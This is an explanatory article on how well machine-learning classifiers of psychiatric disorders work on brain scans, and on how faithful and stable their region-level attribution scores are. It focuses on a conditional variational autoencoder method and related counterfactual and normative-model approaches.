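# Explaining neuroimaging classifiers of psychiatric disorders through region-level attribution: methods, validity and limits

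## Brain scans, regions and diagnostic classifiers

Psychiatrists diagnose schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, autism and depression by interview and observation. Brain scans play little part because nobody has found a brain measurement that reliably tells individual patients from healthy people. Researchers have tried to make scans more useful for diagnosis with machine learning. They train a program on scans of patients and healthy volunteers (controls), and it learns a rule for telling the two groups apart. The trained program, called a diagnostic classifier, then labels a new scan "patient" or "control".

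A classifier's rule may involve millions of numbers, so papers often add a list of the brain regions that drove the output. An attribution method produces this list by giving each model input a number for its part in the output. A region's number is called its region score. The list's usefulness depends on the classifier's inputs and accuracy.

### From scanner to region

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) builds a three-dimensional picture out of small boxes called voxels, each holding one number. Structural MRI takes a single detailed picture of anatomy. Functional MRI takes a series of coarser pictures, called frames, often one every two seconds. The numbers in a functional scan depend on the oxygen level of the blood, which changes when nearby brain tissue becomes active, so they reflect the activity of neurons only slowly and indirectly. In a resting-state scan, the person lies still without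 a task. In 2025, Yamashita, Itahashi and colleagues pooled about 5,000 such scans, each 5 to 15 minutes long, in *Unsupervised feature computation-based feature selection robustly extracted resting-state functional connectivity patterns*.

Before classification, software aligns the frames to correct for head movement and warps every brain onto a common template. It also removes signal that tracks motion and usually keeps only slow fluctuations, below about 0.1 cycles per second. Even with coarse 5-millimetre voxels, a scan still has too many of them, more than 10,000 according to *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI* (Chan, Girish and colleagues, 2024), and each voxel is noisy. Most researchers therefore use an atlas to divide the brain into named patches with fixed boundaries, called regions of interest or simply regions, and average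 the voxels within each one.

A common choice is the Automated Anatomical Labeling (AAL) atlas, whose usual version has 116 regions covering the cortex, deeper structures and the cerebellum. According to *aal SPM12*, a documentation page for the brain-imaging software library Nilearn, the atlas derives from one person's structural scan. Yamashita and colleagues instead used 379 regions, 19 of them below the cortex, whereas the popular Schaefer-100 atlas covers only the cortex. The choice of atlas limits which regions an attribution method can score. For example, the connections that Yamashita and colleagues linked to depression, schizophrenia and autism mainly involved the motor network and the thalamus, a deep structure that could not receive a score in a model built on Schaefer-100.

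Averaging turns a functional scan into a table with one row per frame and one column per region. Each column is a region time series. Some classifiers read this table directly. Many others read functional connectivity, the correlation between the signals of two regions over the scan. If $x_{ti}$ is the signal of region $i$ in frame $t$ and $\bar{x}_i$ its mean, the usual (Pearson) correlation is

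$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t (x_{ti}-\bar{x}_i)(x_{tj}-\bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_{ti}-\bar{x}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (x_{tj}-\bar{x}_j)^2}}$$

A correlation near 1 means that the two regions' signals rise and fall together, but not that one region drives the other or that a nerve tract joins them. With 116 regions, one person's "connectome" is a list of 116 × 115 / 2 = 6,670 correlations, one for each distinct pair. Static connectivity uses the whole scan, while dynamic connectivity slides a shorter window along it and computes a new set of correlations at each position.

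### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a function $f_\theta(x)$ that maps a scan $x$ to a probability of "patient". Training means adjusting the parameters $\theta$ on scans with known labels ($y=1$ for patients, $y=0$ for controls) until the function makes a loss small, typically the cross-entropy

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[y_k\log f_\theta(x_k)+(1-y_k)\log(1-f_\theta(x_k))\big]$$

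where $n$ is the number of people. The function can be as simple as a weighted sum of correlations. It can also be a deep network, such as a graph neural network, which treats regions as nodes and their connections as edges.

High accuracy on the training scans means very little when features outnumber people. If twenty people are each described by 6,670 correlations, then unless the data are degenerate, some weighted sum of those correlations separates any ten people perfectly from the other ten, even if the diagnoses were assigned at random. A classifier that has learned such chance patterns in its sample has overfitted. This risk is common in the field. *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion*, a January 2026 review, describes classifiers built on 19 to 274 people at high risk of psychosis, often with 100 or 1,000 features per person.

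The standard protection is cross-validation. Researchers split the sample into, say, five parts (folds), train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate until every person has been tested once. The protection fails if information about the test people leaks into training. A common mistake is to select the most promising features using the full sample before splitting it.

A subtler weakness of random folds is that they place people from the same hospital, scanned on the same machine, in both the training and test sets. In *Benchmarking External Generalization of SPD Matrix Learning for Resting-State fMRI Connectome Prediction*, Ju, Collas and colleagues (2026) used resting scans from six datasets to predict age, a cleaner target than a diagnosis. When they held out an entire dataset for testing, errors grew and the differences between methods shrank. Mismatched age ranges caused part of the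 increase in error, so scanner differences don't explain all of it.

The choice of measure also matters when one group is larger than the other. *DuSCN-FusionNet* (2026), a classifier of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), was tested on structural scans of 116 controls and 78 patients from one site. A program that always answered "control" would be right for 60% of these people. Its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, because balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity (the share of patients classified correctly) and specificity (the same share for controls). *DuSCN-FusionNet* reached a balanced accuracy of 80.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points over ten folds. Each fold held only about eight patients, so classifying one more or one fewer of them correctly changes the fold's balanced accuracy by about six points.

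Many papers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher output than a randomly chosen control. Chance is again 50%.

### How accurate the classifiers are

*Towards a brain‐based predictome of mental illness*, a 2020 review, describes an early schizophrenia study that reported 100% accuracy on ten patients and ten controls. According to *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, an October 2026 review, small psychiatric imaging studies have reported accuracies of up to 95%, while large studies of the same diagnostic question get about 60 to 65%.

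The most thorough negative result appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2024. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, Winter, Blanke and colleagues trained and tested 4 million models on 856 people with current or past depression and 945 controls, using structural and functional MRI, images of the brain's wiring, and a genetic risk score. Mean accuracies ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%. Combining the kinds of scan did not help, and neither did splitting people by age, sex or treatment. Simulating perfectly reliable measurements did not significantly improve accuracy either, so noisy scans are unlikely to explain the poor results.

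Newer models do somewhat better. Depression models are mainly tested on REST-meta-MDD, a pool of resting scans from Chinese hospitals. *M2LG-DG* (Hasan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,212 patients and 1,057 controls from this pool and tested its model on sites not used in training. *Neurocircuitry-Inspired Hierarchical Graph Causal Attention Networks for Explainable Depression Identification* (Chen, Yang and Wang, 2025) used the same pool. Hasan's group also tested their model on autism, using the international ABIDE collection. *Temporally-resolved deep learning reveals autism symptom-specific neural signatures during naturalistic social experiences* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 555 children, 274 of them autistic, taken both at rest and while they watched films.

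| Study | Disorder and scan | Sample | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Depression, rest | 2,269 people, 22 sites | Four unseen sites | 63.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Depression, rest | 16 sites of the same pool | Each site held out in turn | 73.3% |
| Hasan and colleagues | Autism, rest | 884 people, 20 sites | Two unseen sites | 65.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Autism, rest | 555 children | Five-fold cross-validation | 63.3% |
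| Li and colleagues | Autism, *The Present* (3-minute film) | Same cohort | Five-fold cross-validation | 73.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Autism, *Despicable Me* (10-minute excerpt) | Same cohort | Five-fold cross-validation | 63.6% |

The two depression figures are closer than they look, or at least less comparable, because Chen and colleagues weighted sites by size while Hasan and colleagues counted their four sites equally. Hasan and colleagues also reran thirteen earlier methods on those four sites and got between 52% and 62%, so the sites may simply be hard to classify. Their model's results varied widely between sites. At one site it recognised 46% of patients and 85% of controls, and at another 75% of patients and 38% of controls.

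The film result is more interesting because it suggests that what people do in the scanner matters as much as the network. Within *Despicable Me*, accuracy was 70.1% for a sad segment in which the girls go back to the orphanage, compared with 60.6% for a happy segment and 62.3% for a neutral one. But the accuracy for the sad segment had a spread of 6.6 points, and the cross-validation folds did not hold out whole sites, so it is unclear whether the 73% accuracy would hold at a new hospital.

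Published figures for schizophrenia tend to be higher and the samples smaller. *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* (June 2026) reports that seven networks trained on 101 patients and 91 controls each averaged above 70% in cross-validation. *Comparative Evaluation of Resting-State fMRI Representations for Schizophrenia Classification Using Deep Learning* (October 2026) reports 80.1%, though the patients and controls in one of its two datasets differed in age and sex.

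Much higher averages are still cited. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a July 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of 176 studies that put accuracy for depression at 82.5%, using many kinds of biological and neuropsychological markers. The review warns that researchers have rarely tested such models on outside data. For resting scans from unseen sites, a better expectation is accuracy between the low 60s and low 70s in percentage terms.

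### Why accuracy limits an explanation

Even a perfect attribution method could reveal only what the classifier had learned about the disorder. With equal numbers of patients and controls, a diagnosis carries one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. If errors are spread evenly over both groups, a yes-or-no output that is right 63.6% of the time provides about 0.05 bits of information about the diagnosis, and one that is right 73.1% of the time provides about 0.16 bits.

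Some of that small amount may not come from the brain. Hasan and colleagues gave their model each person's age, sex and years of education along with the scan. Those three facts alone yielded 53.4%, and a simpler version that used only the scan yielded 57.9%, against 63.6% for the full model. A ranking of brain regions leaves out whatever age, sex and education contributed to the model's result.

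Weak classification of individuals does not rule out a real difference between groups. In Yamashita and colleagues' validation data, the connections their method selected had effect sizes (the difference between group means in units of the standard deviation) of 0.40 for depression, 0.37 for schizophrenia and 0.17 for autism. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a single connection with an effect size of 0.40 classifies about 58% of people correctly, which is nearly useless for diagnosis. Diagnostic labels are also imperfect because clinicians do not always agree, so a prediction can be counted as wrong when the label is the mistake. Low accuracy therefore limits what a given model's region scores can reveal, but does not prove that the disorder has no effect on the brain.

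High accuracy does not guarantee that a model detects the disorder. The accuracy may come from a confound, a difference between patients and controls other than the disorder, such as head motion or scanner type.

### What people want region scores for

Developers can use region scores to find faults in a model. If a model relies heavily on the edge of the brain, where head movement leaves strong traces, its developer has reason to suspect that it detects restlessness. The scores can serve this purpose even when the model is inaccurate, because the aim is to find bad models.

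Most papers go further and present their top regions as candidate biomarkers, or measurable signs of the disorder. Chan and colleagues observe that because clinics seldom adopt these models, researchers usually study them for what they might reveal about the illness rather than for prediction. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that an abnormal connection could become a target for treatment, either with magnetic stimulation through the skull or with neurofeedback, in which patients learn to alter their own brain signals. They also caution against choosing targets by a classifier's weights, because training a model to predict gives clean signals priority over large differences. A deep region with a large abnormality but a noisy signal may therefore get hardly any weight.

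The most demanding use of region-level attribution is to justify a diagnosis to a clinician or patient, which is the concern of *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in schizophrenia*, a September 2026 review. For this use, attribution scores must be accurate for the individual, not just on average across a group. At 63.6% classification accuracy, more than a third of the explanations would accompany a wrong diagnosis, and a list of regions would not show which ones.

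### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

All these uses require faithfulness, the degree to which region scores reflect what the model uses, and finding faults in the model requires nothing more. Experiments on the model can test faithfulness, because altering the signal in a high-scoring region should change the output.

Experiments on the model alone cannot show whether a region's score reveals anything about the disorder. A score can be perfectly faithful to the model and still point to a region that matters to the classifier only because patients moved more in the scanner. Many papers assess this by plausibility, the degree to which the scores match existing beliefs about the disorder.

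In a typical example, Hasan and colleagues averaged region scores over time and over test subjects, listed the ten highest, and cited earlier depression research in support. But their ten regions span the cingulate, temporal, frontal, visual, insular, sensorimotor and cerebellar systems, and the depression literature is so large that it might also support ten regions drawn at random from the AAL atlas. A list that matches earlier findings also contains no unexpected regions, which is a problem for a method meant to discover biomarkers.

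Stability is the degree to which region scores stay the same when the model, the training run or the sample changes. Scores can be unstable even when each one is faithful. If a region on the left side of the brain and one on the right carry the same information, one trained network may rely on the left region and another, equally accurate, on the right, so their top-ranked regions differ. Chan and colleagues reviewed 65 studies based on graph neural networks and found that the top features varied greatly between studies of the same disorder. Stable scores can also mislead. If the patients and controls in a dataset were scanned on different scanners, every model trained on it may pick out the same regions because of scanner differences rather than the disorder.

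## Scores from class-conditional reconstruction error

Researchers usually get region scores by applying a separate procedure to a finished classifier. In *Deep Neural Generative Model of Functional MRI Images for Psychiatric Disorder Diagnosis*, Matsubara, Tashiro and Uehara (2017) instead derived them from the same calculation as the diagnosis. Their program reconstructs each scan twice, once assuming the person is a patient and once assuming the person is a control, then chooses the diagnosis that explains the scan better. Most of that comparison splits into one piece per region, which provides the region scores. The paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Biomedical Engineering* in 2019.

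The program is a class-conditional generative model. It learns $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of scans $x$ given a diagnosis $y$, and then uses Bayes' rule to infer the diagnosis. An ordinary classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$ directly. Matsubara and colleagues chose the generative approach because simple generative models had outperformed simple direct classifiers on small datasets, though they concede that this advantage may not carry over to deep networks.

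### How the model describes a frame

The model works on one frame at a time. Let $x_{i,t}$ be the list of 116 region signals (from the AAL atlas) for person $i$ in frame $t$. The model explains this list using the diagnosis $y_i, which stays fixed throughout the scan, and a latent variable $z_{i,t}$, which is a short list of unobserved numbers. The latent variable is meant to capture everything that changes from frame to frame, such as passing thoughts and leftover head movement. In similar models of handwritten digits, the label identifies the digit and the latent variable describes the handwriting, such as stroke thickness.

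A neural network called the decoder takes $z$ and $y$ and outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for every region $k$. These define a bell curve for each region's signal. Once $z$ and $y$ are fixed, the model treats the regions as independent. The probability of a frame given a diagnosis is then an average over all possible values of the latent variable:

$$p_\theta(x_{i,t}\mid y)=\int p_\theta(x_{i,t}\mid z,y)\,p(z)\,dz$$

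where the prior $p(z)$ is a standard bell curve in each dimension. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network, so a second network, the encoder, takes the frame and the label and estimates which values of $z$ could have produced the frame. Its output is another bell curve, $q_\phi(z\mid x_{i,t},y)$. Encoder and decoder together make up a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE).

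With the encoder in place, the model can compute the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-likelihood of the frame:

$$\mathcal L(x_{i,t};y)=\mathbb E_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(x_{i,t}\mid z,y)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x_{i,t},y)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\;\le\;\log p_\theta(x_{i,t}\mid y)$$

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the frame well. The second is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. It penalises the encoder for using unusual values of $z$.

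Training raises the sum of these bounds over all frames and subjects, using each subject's true label. This objective does not reward the model for telling patients from controls. However, the researchers measured diagnostic accuracy on the training subjects every 100 iterations and kept the version of the model that scored best.

### Diagnosis by Bayes' rule

To diagnose a new person, the program computes the bound for every frame under each label and adds up the frames. With equal prior probabilities for the two diagnoses, Bayes' rule gives

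$$p(y=1\mid x_i)\approx\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\mathcal L(x_i;0)-\mathcal L(x_i;1)\big)},\qquad \mathcal L(x_i;y)=\sum_t \mathcal L(x_{i,t};y)$$

The output is "patient" whenever $\mathcal L(x_i;1)$ is the larger of the two bounds.

The formula uses the bound in place of the true log-likelihood. This doesn't affect the diagnosis if the bound falls short by the same amount under both labels. But if the encoder estimates $z$ less accurately under the patient label, the shortfall is larger there, which biases the diagnosis towards "control".

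Adding up frames as if they were independent also makes the probabilities extreme. An average advantage of only 0.1 per frame for the patient label adds up to 15.2 over 152 frames, or odds of about 4 million to one. Neighbouring frames of a slow signal largely repeat each other, so the real evidence is much weaker. The chosen label may still be right, but its probability is not a usable measure of confidence.

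### The contribution weight

Since the decoder treats regions as independent once $z$ and $y$ are fixed, the reconstruction term splits by region. Matsubara and colleagues define the error of region $k$ under label $y$ as its expected negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal E(i,t,k;y)=\mathbb E_{q_\phi}\left[\log\sigma_k+\frac{(x_{i,t,k}-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right]+\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

The contribution weight is the error under the wrong diagnosis minus the error under the right one:

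$$\mathcal W(i,t,k)=\mathcal E(i,t,k;1-y_i)-\mathcal E(i,t,k;y_i)$$

A positive weight means the region's signal fits the person's true diagnosis better than the alternative. A region's published score is the average of its weights over frames and people.

A short derivation connects these weights to the diagnosis. Write $K_{i,t}(y)$ for the KL term of a frame. The bound for that frame is then $-\sum_k\mathcal E(i,t,k;y)-K_{i,t}(y)$. Subtracting the bound for the wrong label from the bound for the right one, and adding up frames, gives

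$$\mathcal L(x_i;y_i)-\mathcal L(x_i;1-y_i)=\sum_t\sum_k\mathcal W(i,t,k)+\sum_t\big[K_{i,t}(1-y_i)-K_{i,t}(y_i)\big]$$

The left side is the model's log-odds for the right diagnosis, which is positive when the model is correct. So the contribution weights add up to the log-odds, apart from a difference of KL terms that comes from the latent variable and is not assigned to any region. This difference can change which diagnosis the model gives. If a person's weights add up to 5, but the KL terms total 9 under the right label and 2 under the wrong one, the log-odds are 5 + 2 − 9 = −2, and the model gets the diagnosis wrong even though its region scores favour the right one. Matsubara and colleagues do not report how large this difference was in their data.

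The remainder exists because their encoder receives the label. *Glioma IDH Classification via CVAE* (2026), which classifies brain tumours by a gene mutation using light scattered by tissue samples, avoids the remainder by giving the encoder only the measurement. The latent variable $z$ is then the same under every label, so the KL terms cancel and any difference in error comes from the label given to the decoder. But the encoder also had a classifier attached, which pushed it to pick up class differences. If $z$ already contains the class, changing the label may alter the reconstruction very little.

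The following example shows what can give a region a high weight. Two regions both have a signal of 0.8 in some frame, and for simplicity the latent variable is assumed to have a single known value under each label. The errors below leave out the constant $\tfrac12\log 2\pi$, which cancels.

| Region | Label | Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation | Error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
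| A | Right | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.61 | |
| A | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| B | Right | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.69 | |
| B | Wrong | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

The decoder predicts region A's signal more accurately under the right label. It predicts region B's signal exactly under both labels, but region B still gets a higher weight than region A because the decoder predicts a narrower range for it under the right label. If these were the only two regions and the KL terms cancelled, the log-odds would be 1.33, or odds of nearly 4 to 1 for the right diagnosis, and region B would contribute more than half of the log-odds.

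Region B can lose its bonus for a narrow range in some frames. If its signal lies a distance $d$ from the predicted mean, its weight is $0.69-1.5d^2$, which is negative when $d$ exceeds 0.68. But if the signals in both regions follow the bell curves predicted under the right label, each region's weight averages about 0.32. The final ranking therefore doesn't show that one region differs between the diagnoses in its expected signal and the other only in how predictable its signal is.

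### Results for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder

Matsubara and colleagues tested the model on ds000030, a public collection of resting scans. They excluded people who had moved too much or whose images did not fit the atlas, which left 48 patients with schizophrenia, 46 with bipolar disorder and 117 controls. They trained a separate model for each disorder and ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times.

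| Result | Schizophrenia | Bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 71.3% | 64.0% |
| Best competing method, balanced accuracy | 67.9% | 62.2% |
| Sensitivity | 58.5% | 65.9% |
| Specificity | 84.9% | 62.1% |
| Plain accuracy | 76.6% | 63.1% |
| Plain accuracy of always answering "control" | 70.9% | 71.8% |

The comparison methods included ordinary neural networks, models of how the scan changes over time, and methods based on functional connectivity. The new model had the best balanced accuracy for both disorders, but its lead was small. Correctly classifying one more patient raises balanced accuracy by about one percentage point, so the lead amounts to roughly three patients for schizophrenia and fewer than two for bipolar disorder.

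The absolute figures are probably too high. Matsubara and colleagues chose the size of the networks, the size of the latent variable and one training setting from a grid of 28 combinations. They picked the combination with the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation, then reported that same accuracy. In a nested design, they would have chosen the settings using only the training data in each fold. They acknowledge the problem, but argue that nesting takes vast computing time and that their design is good enough for comparing models. That is a reasonable defence of the ranking, since they chose the competing models' settings in the same way, but it doesn't justify using the reported accuracy to estimate how the model would do on new patients.

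For schizophrenia, the left and right thalamus clearly had the highest contribution weights. Parts of the temporal lobe, including the fusiform gyrus on its underside, were further down the top ten. For bipolar disorder, many regions had similar scores and none stood out. Its top ten included parts of the cerebellum, the inferior frontal gyrus and again the thalamus. The researchers cite earlier studies that linked these regions to the disorders, but this is evidence only that the results are plausible.

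The contrast between one dominant structure and a flat profile may reflect a difference between the two illnesses, or it may come from the models. The chosen schizophrenia model had 5 latent numbers per frame, and the chosen bipolar model had 100. Five numbers leave much of the variation across 116 regions unexplained, so the class label can improve the reconstruction more. With 100, the latent variable can describe most of the frame without the label. Training the models for both disorders with the same latent size would have shown whether the contrast remained.

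The paper also follows two regions through part of one patient's scan. The reconstructions under the two labels looked much alike. The left anterior cingulate, the region with the lowest score, had a weight close to zero in every frame. The left thalamus had a weight near zero in most of the frames the researchers single out and a very large weight in a few, such as frames 33 and 38. If this patient is typical, a high average can come from a few frames.

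### Whether high-scoring regions contribute to the diagnosis

Some earlier researchers ranked regions by the weights in the first layer of a neural network. Matsubara and colleagues object that a large weight there may lead to a unit that later layers ignore. Their own model diagnoses people by reconstruction error, so they conclude that regions with large errors "certainly contributed to the diagnosis". Taken literally, this is wrong, because a region that the decoder reconstructs equally badly under both labels has a large error but a contribution weight of zero. The claim does hold arithmetically for regions with large differences in error between the two labels, since every contribution weight is a term in the log-odds. This arithmetic doesn't establish whether the ranking shows what the model relies on.

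One difficulty is that a region's weight depends on the true diagnosis. A region with a weight of +2 in half of the people and −2 in the other half strongly affects every prediction, but its average weight is zero, so it would rank near the bottom of the list. The published score therefore measures how much a region helps the model to be right, not how much the model uses it. The weight also cannot be computed for a new patient, whose diagnosis is unknown. The error under "control" minus the error under "patient" can be computed without the diagnosis and shows how far each region favours "patient", but it describes the model's prediction whether or not that prediction is correct.

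Each region also enters the calculation twice. The encoder uses its signal, along with those of the other regions, to estimate $z$, and the decoder then reconstructs it. Changing the thalamus's signal would therefore change $z$ and, through it, the errors of the other 115 regions. The thalamus's contribution weight covers only its own reconstruction. A region with a weight of zero can still matter to the diagnosis. For instance, a suppressor region carries no information about the diagnosis by itself but helps the model cancel noise in another region. Measuring a region's full influence would require altering its signal, rerunning the encoder and calculating the change in the log-odds. Matsubara and colleagues report no such experiment.

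The preparation of the data makes this more serious. The researchers normalised each region's time series to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so every person's thalamus has the same average signal and the same overall variability. Suppose the decoder ignored $z$ and predicted a fixed mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ for the thalamus under each label. Its average error over a scan would be

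$$\log s+\frac{1+m^2}{2s^2}+\tfrac12\log 2\pi$$

for every person, sick or well. The best choice is $m=0$ and $s=1$ under both labels, which gives the thalamus an average weight of exactly zero. Any systematic weight therefore has to come through the latent variable, which the encoder estimates from all 116 regions. The class information must lie largely in joint patterns, that is, in which regions are high or low together. Matsubara and colleagues describe their model in much the same way, as a model of functional connectivity. A high score for the thalamus then means that its relation to other regions differs between patients and controls. The abnormality could be in the thalamus, in the regions it fluctuates with, or in the connections between them.

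The researchers caution that if an atlas split the left thalamus into two parts with nearly the same signal, each part would have a similar influence on the diagnosis. In the worked example, duplicating region A would add a second weight of 0.64, so the region would multiply the odds by 3.6 instead of 1.9, though the scan would contain no new information. The researchers therefore warn against applying the method directly to voxels, where a large structure would outweigh a small one because it contains more of them. Double counting remains a problem with 116 regions. The left and right thalamus tend to fluctuate together, so their two places at the top of the schizophrenia list may amount to one finding.

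The model can still pick up signals unrelated to the disorder, although the researchers also argue that including the diagnosis as an explicit variable avoids this risk. During training, the model will use the label to account for any difference between the groups, including confounds such as head movement. The researchers kept frames with up to 1.5 millimetres of movement, a loose limit that they chose because some of the competing methods needed long unbroken recordings.

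### Chronic back pain and later versions of the model

A better test of the method came from outside psychiatry, in *Classification and characterisation of brain network changes in chronic back pain* (Mano, Kotecha and colleagues, 2018), which Matsubara co-authored. The team trained the same kind of CVAE on patients with back pain and controls from Britain and Japan, using 140 regions and a stricter movement limit of 0.5 millimetres. They then tested the model on 62 people from an American dataset. It averaged 63% accuracy over 100 training runs. A support vector machine, a much simpler classifier that looks for a dividing line between the groups, also got 63% from ordinary correlations. Combining the likelihoods of all 100 CVAEs raised the accuracy to 68%.

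The region scores did less well. Mano and colleagues defined them as before, but summed over frames instead of averaging, and found that the weights varied from run to run and were fairly similar across regions. Among the ten regions that most often had high weights, the frequency fell only from 0.116 for the first to 0.110 for the tenth, so their order means almost nothing.

In a separate analysis in the same paper, they identified 19 of the 140 regions as having changed their membership of brain networks in people with pain. Only two of the 19, both in the right sensorimotor cortex, are among the CVAE's ten, and ten regions drawn at random would include 1.4 of them on average. The two analyses measure different things, so they need not agree, but this overlap gives no real support to the CVAE's list. The thalamus result should also be treated with caution, because a combined model can diagnose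 new people with some success even when its individual training runs disagree about which regions matter.

The original model from Matsubara's group does not link the latent variables $z$ in one frame to those in the next. Kusano, Tashiro and colleagues from the same group added that link in *Deep Generative State-Space Modeling of FMRI Images for Psychiatric Disorder Diagnosis* (2019), using a state-space model, in which each hidden state depends on the previous one. They report better diagnosis than existing methods, but say only that the model "potentially identifies" regions related to the disorders.

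The original model also has no variable for traits that stay constant through a scan, such as age or the layout of the brain. *Deep Generative Model of Individual Variability in fMRI Images of Psychiatric Patients* (Matsubara, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) adds one. The model extracted age, gender and scan site without labels for them, and the researchers report higher accuracy and diagnoses that were fairer with respect to gender. The added variable should also improve region scores, because individual differences no longer have to be captured by the diagnosis or the moment-to-moment variable. It cannot separate the effect of diagnosis from the effect of the scanner if patients and controls were scanned on different machines.

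### Counterfactual scans

A class-conditional model can also generate a counterfactual, a version of a person's scan as it might look under the other diagnosis. Researchers compare this with the original scan and treat the areas that differ as the explanation. This explanation is easier to picture than a difference in log-likelihood, but it is often less closely connected to the diagnosis.

The recent method most similar to Matsubara's classifier uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, add noise to an image, remove it once under each possible label, and check which label gives the smaller reconstruction error. They repeat this 501 times with different amounts of noise and choose the label by vote. On photographs of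 skin lesions, their best diffusion model was 94.8% accurate, against 95.9% for the best ordinary classifier. On chest X-rays, the figures were 86.1% and 91.6%. These datasets had more than 10,000 and 20,000 images, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform in psychiatric studies with 48 patients.

Favero and colleagues' difference maps mark where an image changes when the label does. The maps are calculated differently from the classification, although the researchers say they reveal how the model decides. To draw them, the researchers use a single noise level and guidance, a setting that exaggerates the features of the chosen class. The classification uses reconstruction errors at hundreds of noise levels. Voting also breaks the addition that makes Matsubara's weights interpretable, because each vote records only which total error was smaller, not by how much. A pixel-by-pixel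 difference in error would be closer to the decision than the published maps are.

In *Conditional Variational Autoencoder for Functional Connectivity Analysis of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Sidulova and Park (2023) trained CVAEs on resting scans with age, sex and diagnosis as labels. They took an autistic person's scan, switched the diagnosis to "control" while keeping age and sex the same, and compared connectivity between the original and generated scans. They assume that any difference is due to the changed label. But a CVAE never reproduces its input exactly, even with the correct label, so part of the difference is ordinary reconstruction error. Compression tends to remove noise that regions do not share, which raises the correlations between them. A real scan could therefore look under-connected next to its reconstruction, whatever the person's diagnosis. Matsubara's weight guards against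 this by comparing two reconstructions of the same scan.

Sidulova and Park found under-connectivity, most consistently between the limbic network, which is involved in emotion, and the default mode network, which is most active when the mind wanders. Most of their models showed this pattern, but the exceptions include the convolutional CVAE, the design they judged most effective.

In *CFBrainAug*, Qiao and Li (2026) generate counterfactual connectomes and use them both as extra training data and as explanations. For each person, they find the most similar connectome among training subjects with the opposite diagnosis. They then adjust it to resemble the person's overall network structure while keeping it close to its starting form. They propose as biomarkers the connections that differ most between the person's connectome and the finished counterfactual. At the New York site of the ABIDE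 collection, with 79 autistic people and 105 controls, the extra data raised accuracy from 66.3% to 74.1%.

The counterfactuals are less convincing as explanations. Qiao and Li's definition requires a counterfactual to change the model's diagnosis, but the classifier gave only 66.9% of theirs the intended opposite label, because the procedure that generates them does not use the classifier. The classifier also uses only 100 selected connections out of 6,670, while the explanation ranks all of them, so the top-ranked connection could have no effect on the output. And since every counterfactual starts from a different person, some of the changes will reflect ordinary differences between two people. The gain in accuracy shows that the counterfactuals are useful training data, not that they explain a diagnosis.

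Researchers have begun to set standards for counterfactual structural scans. *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation* (2025) compares six generative models on scans from a study of Alzheimer's disease. Its criteria include effectiveness (whether the intended change took place), minimality (whether everything else stayed the same) and reversibility (whether undoing the change restores the original). Users of these models choose new volumes for particular brain regions and generate a scan to match. This reverses the usual order of explanation by starting from the region. Researchers could test a classifier this way, by shrinking one structure and checking how the output changes.

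Psychiatric disorders are hard for such tools because the brain changes are slight. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) notes that a recent high-quality model worked with two-dimensional slices and obvious effects of ageing, such as enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain). The paper's own three-dimensional model targets the subtler differences typical of psychiatric studies.

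### Autoencoders trained only on healthy people

Matsubara's use of reconstruction error is easy to confuse with that of normative autoencoders. A normative autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct brain scans from healthy people only. Researchers then give it patients' scans and treat a large error as a sign of abnormality.

Pinaya, Mechelli and Sato (2018), in *Using deep autoencoders to identify abnormal brain structural patterns in neuropsychiatric disorders*, trained an autoencoder on structural scans from 1,113 healthy adults. Each scan was represented by 104 measurements, which were the thickness of 68 regions of cortex and the volume of 36 other structures. A person's deviation score was the mean squared error over all 104 measurements, and each region's score was the squared error of its own measurement. They then applied the network to two other datasets, one with 35 schizophrenia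 patients and 40 controls, and the other with 83 autistic people and 105 controls.

Patients deviated more than controls in both datasets. The AUC was 0.707 for schizophrenia and 0.639 for autism, about as good as a conventional classifier trained on the same measurements. The average error was 0.40 for healthy people from the original dataset whom the network had not been trained on, 0.97 for healthy controls in the schizophrenia dataset, and 1.14 for the patients there. The difference between the two healthy groups, who were scanned in different places, was more than three times the difference between patients and controls. This is why Pinaya and colleagues compared patients only with controls from the same dataset.

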